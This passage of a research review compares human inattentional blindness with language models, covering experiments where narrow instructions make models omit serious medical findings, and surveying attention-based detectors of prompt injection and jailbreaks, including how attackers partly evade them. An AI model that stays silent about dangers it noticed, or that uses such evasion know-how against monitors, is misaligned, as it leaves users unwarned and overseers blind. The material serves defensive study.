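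where R_open is 1 if the model reports the danger under the open instruction and 0 if it does not, and R_task is the same for the narrow task. Only items with an R_open of 1 count towards a model's overall gap. With the other items, the model may simply be unable to find the danger.

The first experiment used 64 written radiology cases, which Shin built by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight serious, unrelated findings. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and can kill the patient. The focused instruction asked the model for a detailed work-up of the nodule but did not forbid it to mention anything else.

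In a second experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images, much as Drew, Võ and Wolfe had added a gorilla to scans, and told the models to count the pairs of ribs. The open instruction was to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. The table shows how often four models reported the serious finding or the star. The two OpenAI models date from 2024, and the Claude models are newer.

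| Model | Serious finding, open | Serious finding, focused | Star, open | Star, counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o's gap on the radiology cases was about 0.92. In a later run, both OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases, so they understood the task. When Shin told the four models to report only the nodule, none of them ever reported the other finding.

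A model might report a star under the open instruction only because the wording prompts it to find something odd. Shin tested this by showing the models the images without any added object. No model reported an object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, Haiku never reported one either, but GPT-4o did for 36% of the images, compared with 86% when an object was present. That gives GPT-4o a sensitivity (d′) of 1.38, the measure Nartker and colleagues used for people. The other three models scored between 1.74 and 2.32. All four could distinguish images with an added object from those without, though GPT-4o's high rate under the open instruction partly reflects a tendency to report oddities.

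Shin then tried three larger models on 24 of the radiology cases. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, never reported the serious finding under the focused instruction, but this result rests on only nine cases because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, reported the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and still did so in 96% when the instruction forbade any mention of other findings or safety concerns.

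These results suggest that reasoning before answering is not enough to prevent omissions, but that omissions are not inevitable in transformers. Shin's explanation is that developers give different weight in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers. Outsiders cannot check this without details of the training.

A second model could also recover findings that the first left out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and instructed it to flag any critical finding the reports had omitted. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the 24 findings, and Sonnet flagged all of them. Sonnet also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 cases that contained no such finding. Sonnet's instruction was open-ended, so the experiment mainly confirms that GPT-4o mini's instruction, rather than the difficulty of the cases, caused the omissions.

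### Overlooking or obeying?

A model that is asked about a nodule and writes only about the nodule has arguably done what it was told. Shin replies that the same is true of people. Viewers missed the gorilla because the experimenters had told them to count passes. Shin cites a clinical example in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

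The reply establishes that an instruction can cause omissions in both people and models, but not that it does so in the same way. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, so anyone who had seen the gorilla but thought it irrelevant could say so. Shin did not ask the models a similar question. Doing so would not have settled the matter anyway, because a model can reread the case description before it answers, whereas a viewer cannot rewatch the video.

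A model's silence when it is banned from mentioning anything else is the weakest evidence of blindness, since a radiologist under the same orders might also keep quiet about something they had seen. The focused instruction is a better test, but a model may still have noticed the danger and treated it as outside the request. Opus 4.8 began one report by explaining that, although the request covered only the nodule, it could not "ethically ignore" the other finding. That model had evidently noticed the finding and was deciding whether to report it. The other models' answers do not show whether they decided not to report the finding or never considered it.

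In another experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With no specific question, the models reported the serious finding every time. A single question reduced the rate to nearly zero and cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers grew to about 1,046 characters and Haiku reported the finding in 88% of cases, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. If the questions had used up a limited capacity, Haiku should have done worse as Shin added more of them. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the amount of work. This suggests that the models omit the finding because they interpret the question narrowly, rather than because they fail to process the case.

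The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Shin worked alone, and the 64 cases were built from 16 parts, so they are less varied than 64 real ones. When Shin allowed for this, the plausible range for GPT-4o's rate of 0.08 was 0.00 to 0.23. The two language models that judged the answers were also among those tested, and they were given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When they were given full answers in a rerun three weeks later, the OpenAI models' rates rose to 0.19 and 0.20. These rates are still far below 1.00, but the cut-off may have made the Claude models look worse too.

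Shin also found two duplicated scenes among the 12 pictures and two that were not X-rays, though leaving these out barely changed the results. A pilot with real abnormalities gave examples of the same effect. For example, one model mentioned an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question, but not when it was counting ribs. The judges disagreed too often about real X-rays for Shin to calculate reliable rates.

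Shin cites two related studies. MixRea, a 2026 benchmark by Cai and colleagues, found that models with an explicit task miss subtle cues in multiple-choice problems. In 2025, Yan and colleagues found that models that accept images often carry out a faulty request, such as one about an object that is not in the picture, without pointing out the fault, even though they could detect such faults when asked explicitly. Both studies support Shin's general pattern, but they do not replicate the experiment, because neither first established that a model would report a particular danger and then distracted it with a task.

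### Magic tricks for a machine

Misdirection of attention should not fool a system that processes its whole input instead of choosing where to look. Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019) explored this in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, using DeepLabCut, a neural network that tracks objects in video. DeepLabCut is not a language model, but both process their whole input.

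A professional magician performed short coin tricks without speech, social cues or special props. A person then marked the coins' positions in about 5% of the frames, and the network learned to mark the rest. When a coin was out of sight, the person clicked where she thought it was, so the network also learned her guesses.

| What the magician did | Person fooled? | Network fooled? | Explanation |
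|---|---|---|---|
| Threw or dropped a hidden coin (two tricks) | Yes | Yes | Both infer that the coin is in the closed fist |
| Dragged coins that were visible at times | Yes | No | Too much happens at once for a person to follow |
| Placed a coin on the table in view | Yes | No | The person's attention is elsewhere |
| Grasped several coins | Yes | No | People assume that each hand takes one |
| Threw a coin badly on purpose | No | Yes | The coin is side-on and does not look round |
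| Grasped the coins slowly on purpose | No | No | The number in each hand is easy to see |

The coin placed on the table is the clearest case of misdirected attention, and the network detected it at once. However, the researchers classified the tricks by their own judgement, without counting how many spectators each one fooled. They also trained and tested the network on frames from the same video.

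The two tricks that fooled both the person and the network worked on the network because it had learned from a person who was guessing wrongly. A system without human limits on attention can therefore still learn a human error from its training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so when one makes a typically human mistake, it may be copying the mistake without sharing its cause.

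Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, showed models of that period pictures in which two identical objects look different to people. The models mostly did not answer as people would, and often could not tell that two objects were the same even without an illusion. But the larger versions gave more humanlike answers, which were less accurate about what was in the picture.

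### A workspace with limited room

For the mechanism to be shared, something inside the model would have to limit what it can use at one time. Neuroscientists have proposed such a limit in people. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes, including those for speech and planning. The workspace has little room, so attending to one thing can keep another out. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, explain failures to see the gorilla in this way.

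Researchers at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues started from the fact that people can usually put into words what they are aware of. They searched for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated

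J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h alters h_final. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects that are peculiar to one context. They could then translate any activation into a ranked list of words:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

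Here W is the table the model normally uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling step. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the part of the model's activations a small number of these words can account for.

The J-space does more than prepare words for output. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space along the way. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such replacements worked on 70% of similar two-step questions with Sonnet 4.5.

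The question a model is asked also affects what enters the J-space. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage preceded by different questions. When Claude was asked to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. The word did appear there as Claude read the passage when the question was what part of speech would come next. This resembles an attentional set, because the task changed which facts about the passage became available for report.

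Claude could also use information that was not in the J-space. When it continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear there when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. In one example, replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

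To estimate how much the J-space can hold, the researchers had Claude read lists of up to 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words Claude had read at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words quickly disappeared. Claude could also hold two concepts in mind at once, but had trouble solving a multi-step sum while holding another concept.

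Avoiding a word seems to require more than saying it does. The researchers gave Claude passages that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. When they removed the concept from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name it but failed to avoid it about five times as often. This resembles Gilbert's proposal that rejecting a statement takes an extra step. But avoiding a word is much simpler than refusing a harmful request, and the researchers removed the concept directly instead of distracting the model.

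### How much like a human workspace?

Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the research and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The experts agree that the lens reveals something important but disagree about how closely what it reveals resembles a human workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache are the most favourable and call the finding a landmark. They had expected a sharper limit than the early J-space estimate of about 25 items, since people can hold only three or four in working memory. The word lists partly resolved this concern, because many of those 25 words turned out to express the same idea. They also note that an extra task impaired Claude's performance only moderately, and that it remains unclear whether Claude's limits are like those of people.

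Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of Claude's internal representations are especially available for reasoning and report. But they are not convinced that these form a single, unified stream, as the contents of a workspace should. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms that do not compete. In that case, there would be no reason to expect a distraction that fills the J-space with one subject to push another out. The lens also recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could make the capacity look smaller than it is.

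Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. He suspects that some finer details may have other explanations or may not apply to other models.

Even if the two systems closely matched in function, they would work very differently. In the brain, signals that cycle through the same circuits keep information in the workspace, but a transformer has no such loops while it processes a single token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that human working memory fades within seconds, whereas Claude can retrieve information from any earlier point in the text. A model that leaves a danger out of one answer can therefore still find it when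 writing the next, while a viewer who misses the gorilla has no second chance to see it.

The largest gap in the comparison is that Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They know that the question put to the model affects what enters, but not which parts of the model select what is relevant to that question. Until this is known, nobody can say whether surrounding text could keep a harmful request, or a serious medical finding, out of the J-space.

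The lens could still help decide whether Shin's models overlooked the serious finding or chose not to mention it. If words for the finding appeared in the J-space while a model wrote only about the nodule, it would be more likely that the model chose to leave the finding out. In a similar omission described by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and did not mention them in its answer, although its J-space had contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while it read them. If such words were absent, it would be more likely that the model overlooked the finding, but not certain, because the line lengths show that a model can use information the lens does not detect. Neither Shin nor Gurnee and colleagues ran this test.

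### The findings compared

The table compares nine findings about people with what researchers have found in models. A match in behaviour means only that models do something similar.

| Human finding | Does behaviour match? | Does the mechanism match? | What is untested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional set | Yes, in most models | Partly: the task changes what enters the J-space | Whether resembling ignored material makes an item easier to miss |
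| Load | Mixed | Uncertain: the J-space may have limited room | Harder tasks that leave the length and scope of the answer unchanged |
| Salience | Possibly | Unknown | The same danger made more or less conspicuous |
| Looking without seeing | No direct equivalent | No: models have no gaze | Whether attention weight on a danger predicts that a model reports it |
| Traces of what was missed | Yes, apparently stronger in models | Similar in function, different in construction | Whether activations still contain a finding that the answer omits |
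| Forewarning | Possibly | Unknown | A warning added to an unchanged narrow task |
| Expertise, compared with model scale | Inconsistent in both | Doubtful: size is not practice | Whether specialist training causes more omissions |
| Social cues | Unknown for gaze | Unlikely | A magician's gaze in a video shown to a model |
| False solutions | Unknown | Possible | Whether a discredited explanation hides the right one |

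Attentional set has the best evidence in language models, but that evidence covers only part of the human finding. Shin varied how narrow the task was. For people, it also matters whether the danger resembles what they have to ignore, and Shin did not vary this. A closer test would give a model two kinds of record, tell it to process one kind and ignore the other, and then insert a warning written in the style of one or the other.

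Load affects models, but not in the way load theory predicts for people. In Shin's experiment, extra questions about the nodule made Haiku more likely to report the other finding. But demanding planted tasks drew DeepSeek-R1 away from its original task when it was using tools, and Claude struggled to do a sum while holding another concept. These results may differ because load matters most when a model can't write down its intermediate steps. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude did much worse on mathematics problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out its reasoning. This explanation would also fit the results for gpt-oss-120b, whose safety declined less in long contexts when it reasoned more.

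Under the focused instruction, the four models reported 58% to 97% of hazards in driving scenarios, such as a child entering the road, far more than they reported in the radiology cases. Shin attributes this difference to salience. But relevance could also explain it, because a child in the road matters more to someone describing the car ahead than a collapsed lung does to someone describing a nodule. The images give no clear support for salience. While counting ribs, Sonnet reported the faint disc in 70% of images and the yellow star, which is more conspicuous to people, in 54%. With about 24 images of each, that difference could be chance.

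A model has no gaze, so it cannot look at something without seeing it. Researchers could still test for a related effect in an open model by measuring whether its attention heads give less weight to a danger when the answer leaves it out. If the weight stayed the same, the omission would have to arise later in the processing.

Traces of unreported information are clearer in models than in people. People who denied seeing an unexpected object did only a little better than guessing when they had to choose its features. Models reported nearly every omitted medical finding when Shin changed the instruction, but they had the advantage of reading the case again. Claude's use of line lengths is better evidence, because Claude could not have been rereading for a different question. The attention heads that still pushed Llama towards refusal during successful jailbreaks are a weaker parallel, because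 they may have responded to the attack text instead of the harmful request.

Specific warnings help people more than general ones. Shin's open instruction for the images was a general warning that mentioned anything unexpected or artificial without naming a star or a disc, and the models then reported most of the objects. General warnings may work better on models than on people, but the open instruction also removed the task of counting ribs, so either change could explain the improvement. A test that kept the counting task and added only the warning would separate the two effects.

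Model size is a poor measure of expertise, which comes from practice at one kind of task. Among the models that Shin tested, the developer predicted omissions better than size did. GPT-4o omitted as much as the smaller GPT-4o mini, while Opus 4.8 omitted far less than the smaller Claude models. Size is more like general mental capacity, which also has little relation to whether people notice an unexpected object. The counterpart of Robson and Tangen's fingerprint analysts would be a model trained intensively to assess lung nodules. If expertise works the same way in models, that training should make the model better at describing nodules and more likely to leave out everything else.

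Zaghi-Lara and colleagues excluded social cues from their coin tricks, so their network provides no evidence about the effect of a magician's gaze. A language model that receives only text has no gaze to follow. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can affect which speaker a model attributes it to, but this concerns authority rather than where to direct attention. Researchers could test the effect of gaze by showing models that accept video the same trick with the magician looking at the correct hand or the wrong one. The experiment would need little-known tricks, because even a clear effect might come from descriptions of magic in the training data.

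For false solutions, the evidence from models is only indirect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences containing an artificial blend of two countries' names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled sharply on one country. When Claude was told to ignore an idea, that idea also appeared in the J-space more often than if nobody had mentioned it. A model that settles early on one interpretation and keeps a rejected idea active might well get stuck on a false solution, as Thomas and Didierjean's participants did.

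The effect of a false explanation would be easier to test with models than with people. A person who has heard the explanation can't then be tested as if they hadn't, so psychologists need a separate group for comparison. Researchers can give the same model the same puzzle many times in fresh conversations, with the false explanation, without it, or with an equally long remark that explains nothing.

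## Can reading a model's attention reveal an attack?

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can record every attention weight it computes. If an attack draws attention away from the text the model should be following, these records might reveal the attack before the model starts to answer. Most research on this idea concerns prompt injection, where the defender usually knows which text contains the instructions and which text the model should only read.

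### How Attention Tracker works

The best-known detector of this kind is *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024). It divides the input into the instruction, which comes from the user or developer, and the data, such as an email to summarise. When someone has planted a command in the data, certain attention heads move weight from the instruction to that command. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. They found it was stronger in the types of attack that succeeded more often.

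For each head, the detector measures how the last token of the input divides its attention:

focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data))

Here A is the total weight that the head gives to the tokens in that part of the input. The paper describes focus as A(instruction), but its released code uses the ratio, according to Kawasaki and Lee's *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The ratio excludes weight on formatting and on the first token of the context, which can take up most of a head's attention.

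Few heads show the effect reliably, so the first step is to find them. Hung and colleagues wrote a trivial instruction and had GPT-4 generate 30 random sentences to serve as data. They then made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a simple competing command. They kept a head if

mean focus without attack − 4 SD > mean focus under attack + 4 SD

where each SD is the standard deviation within that group. Suppose a head's mean focus falls from 0.70 to 0.30 under attack. If both standard deviations are 0.04, the comparison is 0.54 against 0.46 and the head qualifies. If both are 0.06, it is 0.46 against 0.54 and the head fails, although its average fell just as much.

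For a new input, the detector averages the focus of the chosen heads and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Here is an invented example with three heads.

| Head | Weight on instruction | Weight on data | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger an alarm even though head C still favours the instruction.

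On Llama 3 8B, only three of the 1,024 heads (about 0.3%) qualified. Using just these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one set of attacks, compared with 0.821 using all the heads. Across five small models from 2024 and two sets of attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00.

One of the two sets, deepset, had no instructions for the attacks to compete with, so the researchers added a dummy one. They also tried other dummy instructions on a small Qwen2 model, and even a meaningless string of letters gave an AUROC of 0.97. The chosen heads may therefore respond to any command in the data, whether or not it conflicts with what the user wants.

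### From short texts to agents

Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks in which the planted command arrives inside long, structured tool output. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues. They also built a classifier, AttnDA, that uses every head instead of a chosen few. The table shows the average AUROC of both detectors when fitted to the artificial sentences and when fitted to examples from the dataset being tested.

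| Test | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, artificial sentences | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing on average, though its scores ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2. AttnDA did well only when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo itself. It scored between 0.62 and 0.65 when trained on any of the other three datasets.

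Length is one likely reason, because longer data can take more of a head's attention even without an attack. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the score only slightly. But the AgentDojo inputs were much longer than the deepset ones, and on Llama 3 the scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

Attention also moved in unexpected directions. AttnDA multiplies each head's focus by

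weight = (mean focus under attack − mean focus without attack) / (sum of the two variances)

and adds up the results. (The full formula includes a small correction for limited data.) A head counts for more if attacks change its focus a lot compared with its usual variation, and the sign shows whether focus rises or falls. On AgentDojo, 42% of Qwen2's heads gave *more* of their attention to the instruction during an attack. These heads accounted for 27% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Attention Tracker discards all such heads, because it keeps only those whose focus falls.

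The AgentDojo results come from 51 samples, which Kawasaki and Lee divided between training and testing. They estimate that AttnDA's true AUROC after training on AgentDojo is between 0.84 and 1.00. Attention Tracker's 0.62 falls below this range, but the range does not account for the uncertainty of training on so few examples.

At 2,048 tokens, reading attention also raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a probe on the model's activations needed only 2.2. The standard method stores the weights between every pair of tokens, so the extra memory grows with the square of the input's length. But both detectors need only the last token's weights, and Kawasaki and Lee expect that a better implementation could reduce the memory use.

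### The presence of an attack and its influence

Kawasaki and Lee counted every input with a planted command as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey separated successful attacks from failed ones. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and had another language model judge whether the answers followed the planted command. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table shows how well five detectors distinguished each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

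| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe (Ye and colleagues) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a probe trained to detect whether an input contains a planted command, and Gupta and Tembey used the Jacobian lens to look for concepts related to attacks. Both methods detected failed attacks better than successful ones, perhaps because an obvious attack produces a strong internal sign and is also easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the data just before it answers, which is closer to measuring the attack's influence.

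The best detector therefore depends on whether the goal is to detect successful attacks or all attacks. Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both Qwen and Gemma, but across all attacks it ranked third on Qwen and fourth on Gemma.

The successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length or wording. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made by the same method. Their extra text could lower the focus score by itself, and these versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma. But they make up only 7% on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of that advantage. The result still doesn't prove that the shift in attention made the attacks succeed, since attention weights alone are weak evidence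 about causes.

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used attention to predict whether an attack would succeed. They calculated the focus ratio for every head and trained two probes on these ratios. One detects whether a planted command is present. The other, trained only on attacked inputs, predicts whether the model will follow the command. Across six open models and four tasks, the presence probe detected planted commands with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained to predict success.

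The two probes also used different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, the presence probe needed only about ten heads per task, and focus on the instruction fell in most of them. The success probe typically used 100 to 300 heads, and focus rose about as often as it fell. Some heads may therefore focus more on the instruction even when the model disobeys it.

Predicting whether an attack will succeed matters because blocking every input that contains a planted command also stops the user's legitimate task. When Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of a text, 322 of 500 attacks failed even with the plainest instructions from the developer. A detector that blocks every attack would have blocked all 322 needlessly. BASIS, which blocks an input only when both probes flag it, blocked 12% of the failed attacks and let through 8 of the 178 successful ones. With the most carefully worded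 instructions, all 500 attacks failed and BASIS blocked none of them.

An attacker who can see the probes' scores can partly defeat them. In the hardest such test, with 50 inputs, BASIS caught 73% of successful attacks, down from 94%. Overall, 24% of these attacks both fooled the model and got past the defence, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks.

Attention Tracker also reached 1.000 in Qin and colleagues' test of whether an attack was present, far above its results on failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's study. The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Qin and colleagues added standard attacks to the texts of four simple tasks, whereas Gupta and Tembey embedded commands in realistic material such as support tickets. Attention Tracker's poor result on AgentDojo could also partly reflect failed attacks, because Kawasaki and Lee did not report which attacks succeeded. But AttnDA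 succeeded after training on AgentDojo, which suggests that the attention weights contained evidence of the attacks that Attention Tracker's fixed rule did not detect.

### When the data should contain instructions

Some instructions in the data are legitimate. A grammar checker might advise a writing assistant to shorten long sentences, which is what the user wants. A detector that looks for any command in the data would wrongly flag this advice.

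*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of input: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with one that supports it, and those with none. The classifier uses the attention between each token of the input and each token of the instruction that should take priority. For example, a 50-token tool result and a 20-token user request form 1,000 token pairs, each with a weight from every attention head in the model. The more accurate version of the classifier processes each pair separately before averaging, so it keeps details that Attention Tracker's single average loses.

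Jia and colleagues tested the detectors in eight areas, such as coding and shopping, on agents they had not used for training. In each area, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of the conflicting instructions and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the other inputs. Attention Tracker missed between 1% and 49% of the conflicting instructions in tool results, and between 49% and 95% of those from users trying to override the developer's rules.

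The second comparison may be unfair to Attention Tracker. The detector wrongly flagged at most 2% of the other user inputs, so a more sensitive threshold might have caught many more attacks. Jia and colleagues report error rates at one threshold rather than AUROC, so we can't tell whether the detector ranked the inputs badly or the threshold was wrong.

GPT-4o generated both the training and test examples, which may have made AlignSentinel's task easier. On another team's benchmark, the more accurate version still made almost no errors on tool results, but it missed up to about 10% of users' attempts to override the developer's rules.

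### What else might a detector be reading?

A detector can do well in tests by recognising something that merely accompanies attacks, which researchers call shortcut learning. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate attacks from harmless text, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. In the usual test, on new examples from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

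Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset an example came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the layer and how Fomin represented the activations. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of text, so the one-sided datasets cannot fully explain the drop.

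When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified an example's dataset, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by another 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks.

Attention may be less prone to this problem than activations. When Kawasaki and Lee trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker, but only 0.58 for a probe on activations. They suggest that attention weights reveal less about the particular words in a text, so a detector has fewer irrelevant details to learn.

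Attention can still reflect an input's length. For one test, Kawasaki and Lee made harmless emails by having a language model delete the planted commands from the attacked ones. This left the harmless emails shorter, sometimes only a few words long. The difference in length may partly explain Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.89 on this test.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how much such differences can matter. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model that can use websites by reading screenshots. A probe on its activations detected malicious banners on web pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They then kept each banner's position, colour and size but changed its content.

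| What the banner contained | AUROC against pages without a banner | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected gibberish as easily as a malicious instruction and could not tell the two apart, so it was mostly detecting a banner with text. But it ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions more often than chance, which suggests the content may have had some effect. Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions and 20 test sessions, too few to estimate the size of that effect.

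The probes for commands planted in text had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used only four numbers, including the change in the input's length, scored 1.000. The perfect score was inevitable because every attack lengthened the input, while the harmless versions stayed the same length. In real use, nobody would have an unattacked copy to measure the change against. A more revealing test added harmless text of roughly similar length, and the probes usually scored it higher than the malicious text.

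These probes read activations rather than attention weights, but it would be useful to test both kinds of detector with harmless text that is as long and conspicuous as the malicious instructions. A detector should not flag this text. The supporting instructions in Jia and colleagues' benchmark come close to such a test, though the researchers did not match them for length.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to monitor

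Detectors based on focus need the exact point where the instruction ends and the data begins. Kawasaki and Lee found that the original Attention Tracker code could misplace this boundary by a token because it added an extra marker at the start of the text. In a well-designed agent, the developer can correct such errors because the software records which text came from a tool.

A jailbreak has no such boundary, because the same user writes both the harmful request and the surrounding text. The developer's instructions could serve as the trusted part, as they did when Jia and colleagues studied users who tried to override them. But a model's refusal to help make a weapon comes mainly from training. Attention weights can't show that the model is neglecting a rule against such help if the rule isn't in the context.

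The attention rate that Hu and colleagues used in their study of jailbreaks avoids this problem by measuring attention to the harmful request itself. Calculating it requires knowing which tokens make up the request and how much attention they would receive alone. Researchers can get both for an attack they build, but a defender who receives an unfamiliar prompt has neither. A separate classifier could mark suspicious passages, but if it can recognise a harmful request, it can already flag the prompt, and measuring attention would add only an estimate of whether the model is likely to comply. When an attacker splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, even a good classifier might find nothing to mark.

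Kadali and Papalexakis look for jailbreaks without locating the request. They record a layer's activations, or the output of its attention heads, for every token in many prompts. They then use a mathematical method called tensor decomposition to reduce these measurements to a few recurring patterns. A classifier labels a prompt as a jailbreak or not based on the strength of each pattern in it. They also found distinctive patterns in Mamba, a language model without attention heads, so such patterns can occur without attention. But this approach loses the main advantage of the focus score, that a low value has a clear meaning. A pattern that is common in jailbreaks might reflect a harmful purpose, a habit of attackers or just the length of their prompts.

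### Monitoring where people look

Human attention can also be monitored to some extent. Many cars have a camera that follows the driver's eyes and head, and European Union rules now require new cars to warn distracted drivers. One measure used in driving research, percent road centre, is the share of a driver's recent gaze that falls on the road ahead. It resembles Attention Tracker's focus score, which measures how much a model attends to the instruction.

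The two measures also have a similar weakness. Drivers who look at a screen look at the road less. But in 2005 Trent Victor, Joanne Harbluk and Johan Engström found that drivers doing a demanding listening task looked at the centre of the road *more*, although part of their attention was on the task. An alarm that responds only when drivers look at the road less would miss these drivers, just as Attention Tracker ignores heads whose focus on the instruction rises during an attack.

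Researchers also track radiologists' eyes, mainly to study why radiologists miss things. In a 1978 study, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody sorted missed lung nodules by whether the radiologist had looked at them and for how long. In most cases the radiologist had looked at the nodule. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla in Drew, Võ and Wolfe's experiment had also looked at it. Eye tracking can therefore show which parts of a scan nobody examined, but often not that someone looked at an abnormality without recognising it.

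A model's internals provide more information than a record of a person's gaze. Psychologists can infer some covert attention from brain recordings in a laboratory, but a model's operator can measure every attention head on every input and train a probe to predict what the model will do next. Such a probe has no practical equivalent for a driver or a radiologist.

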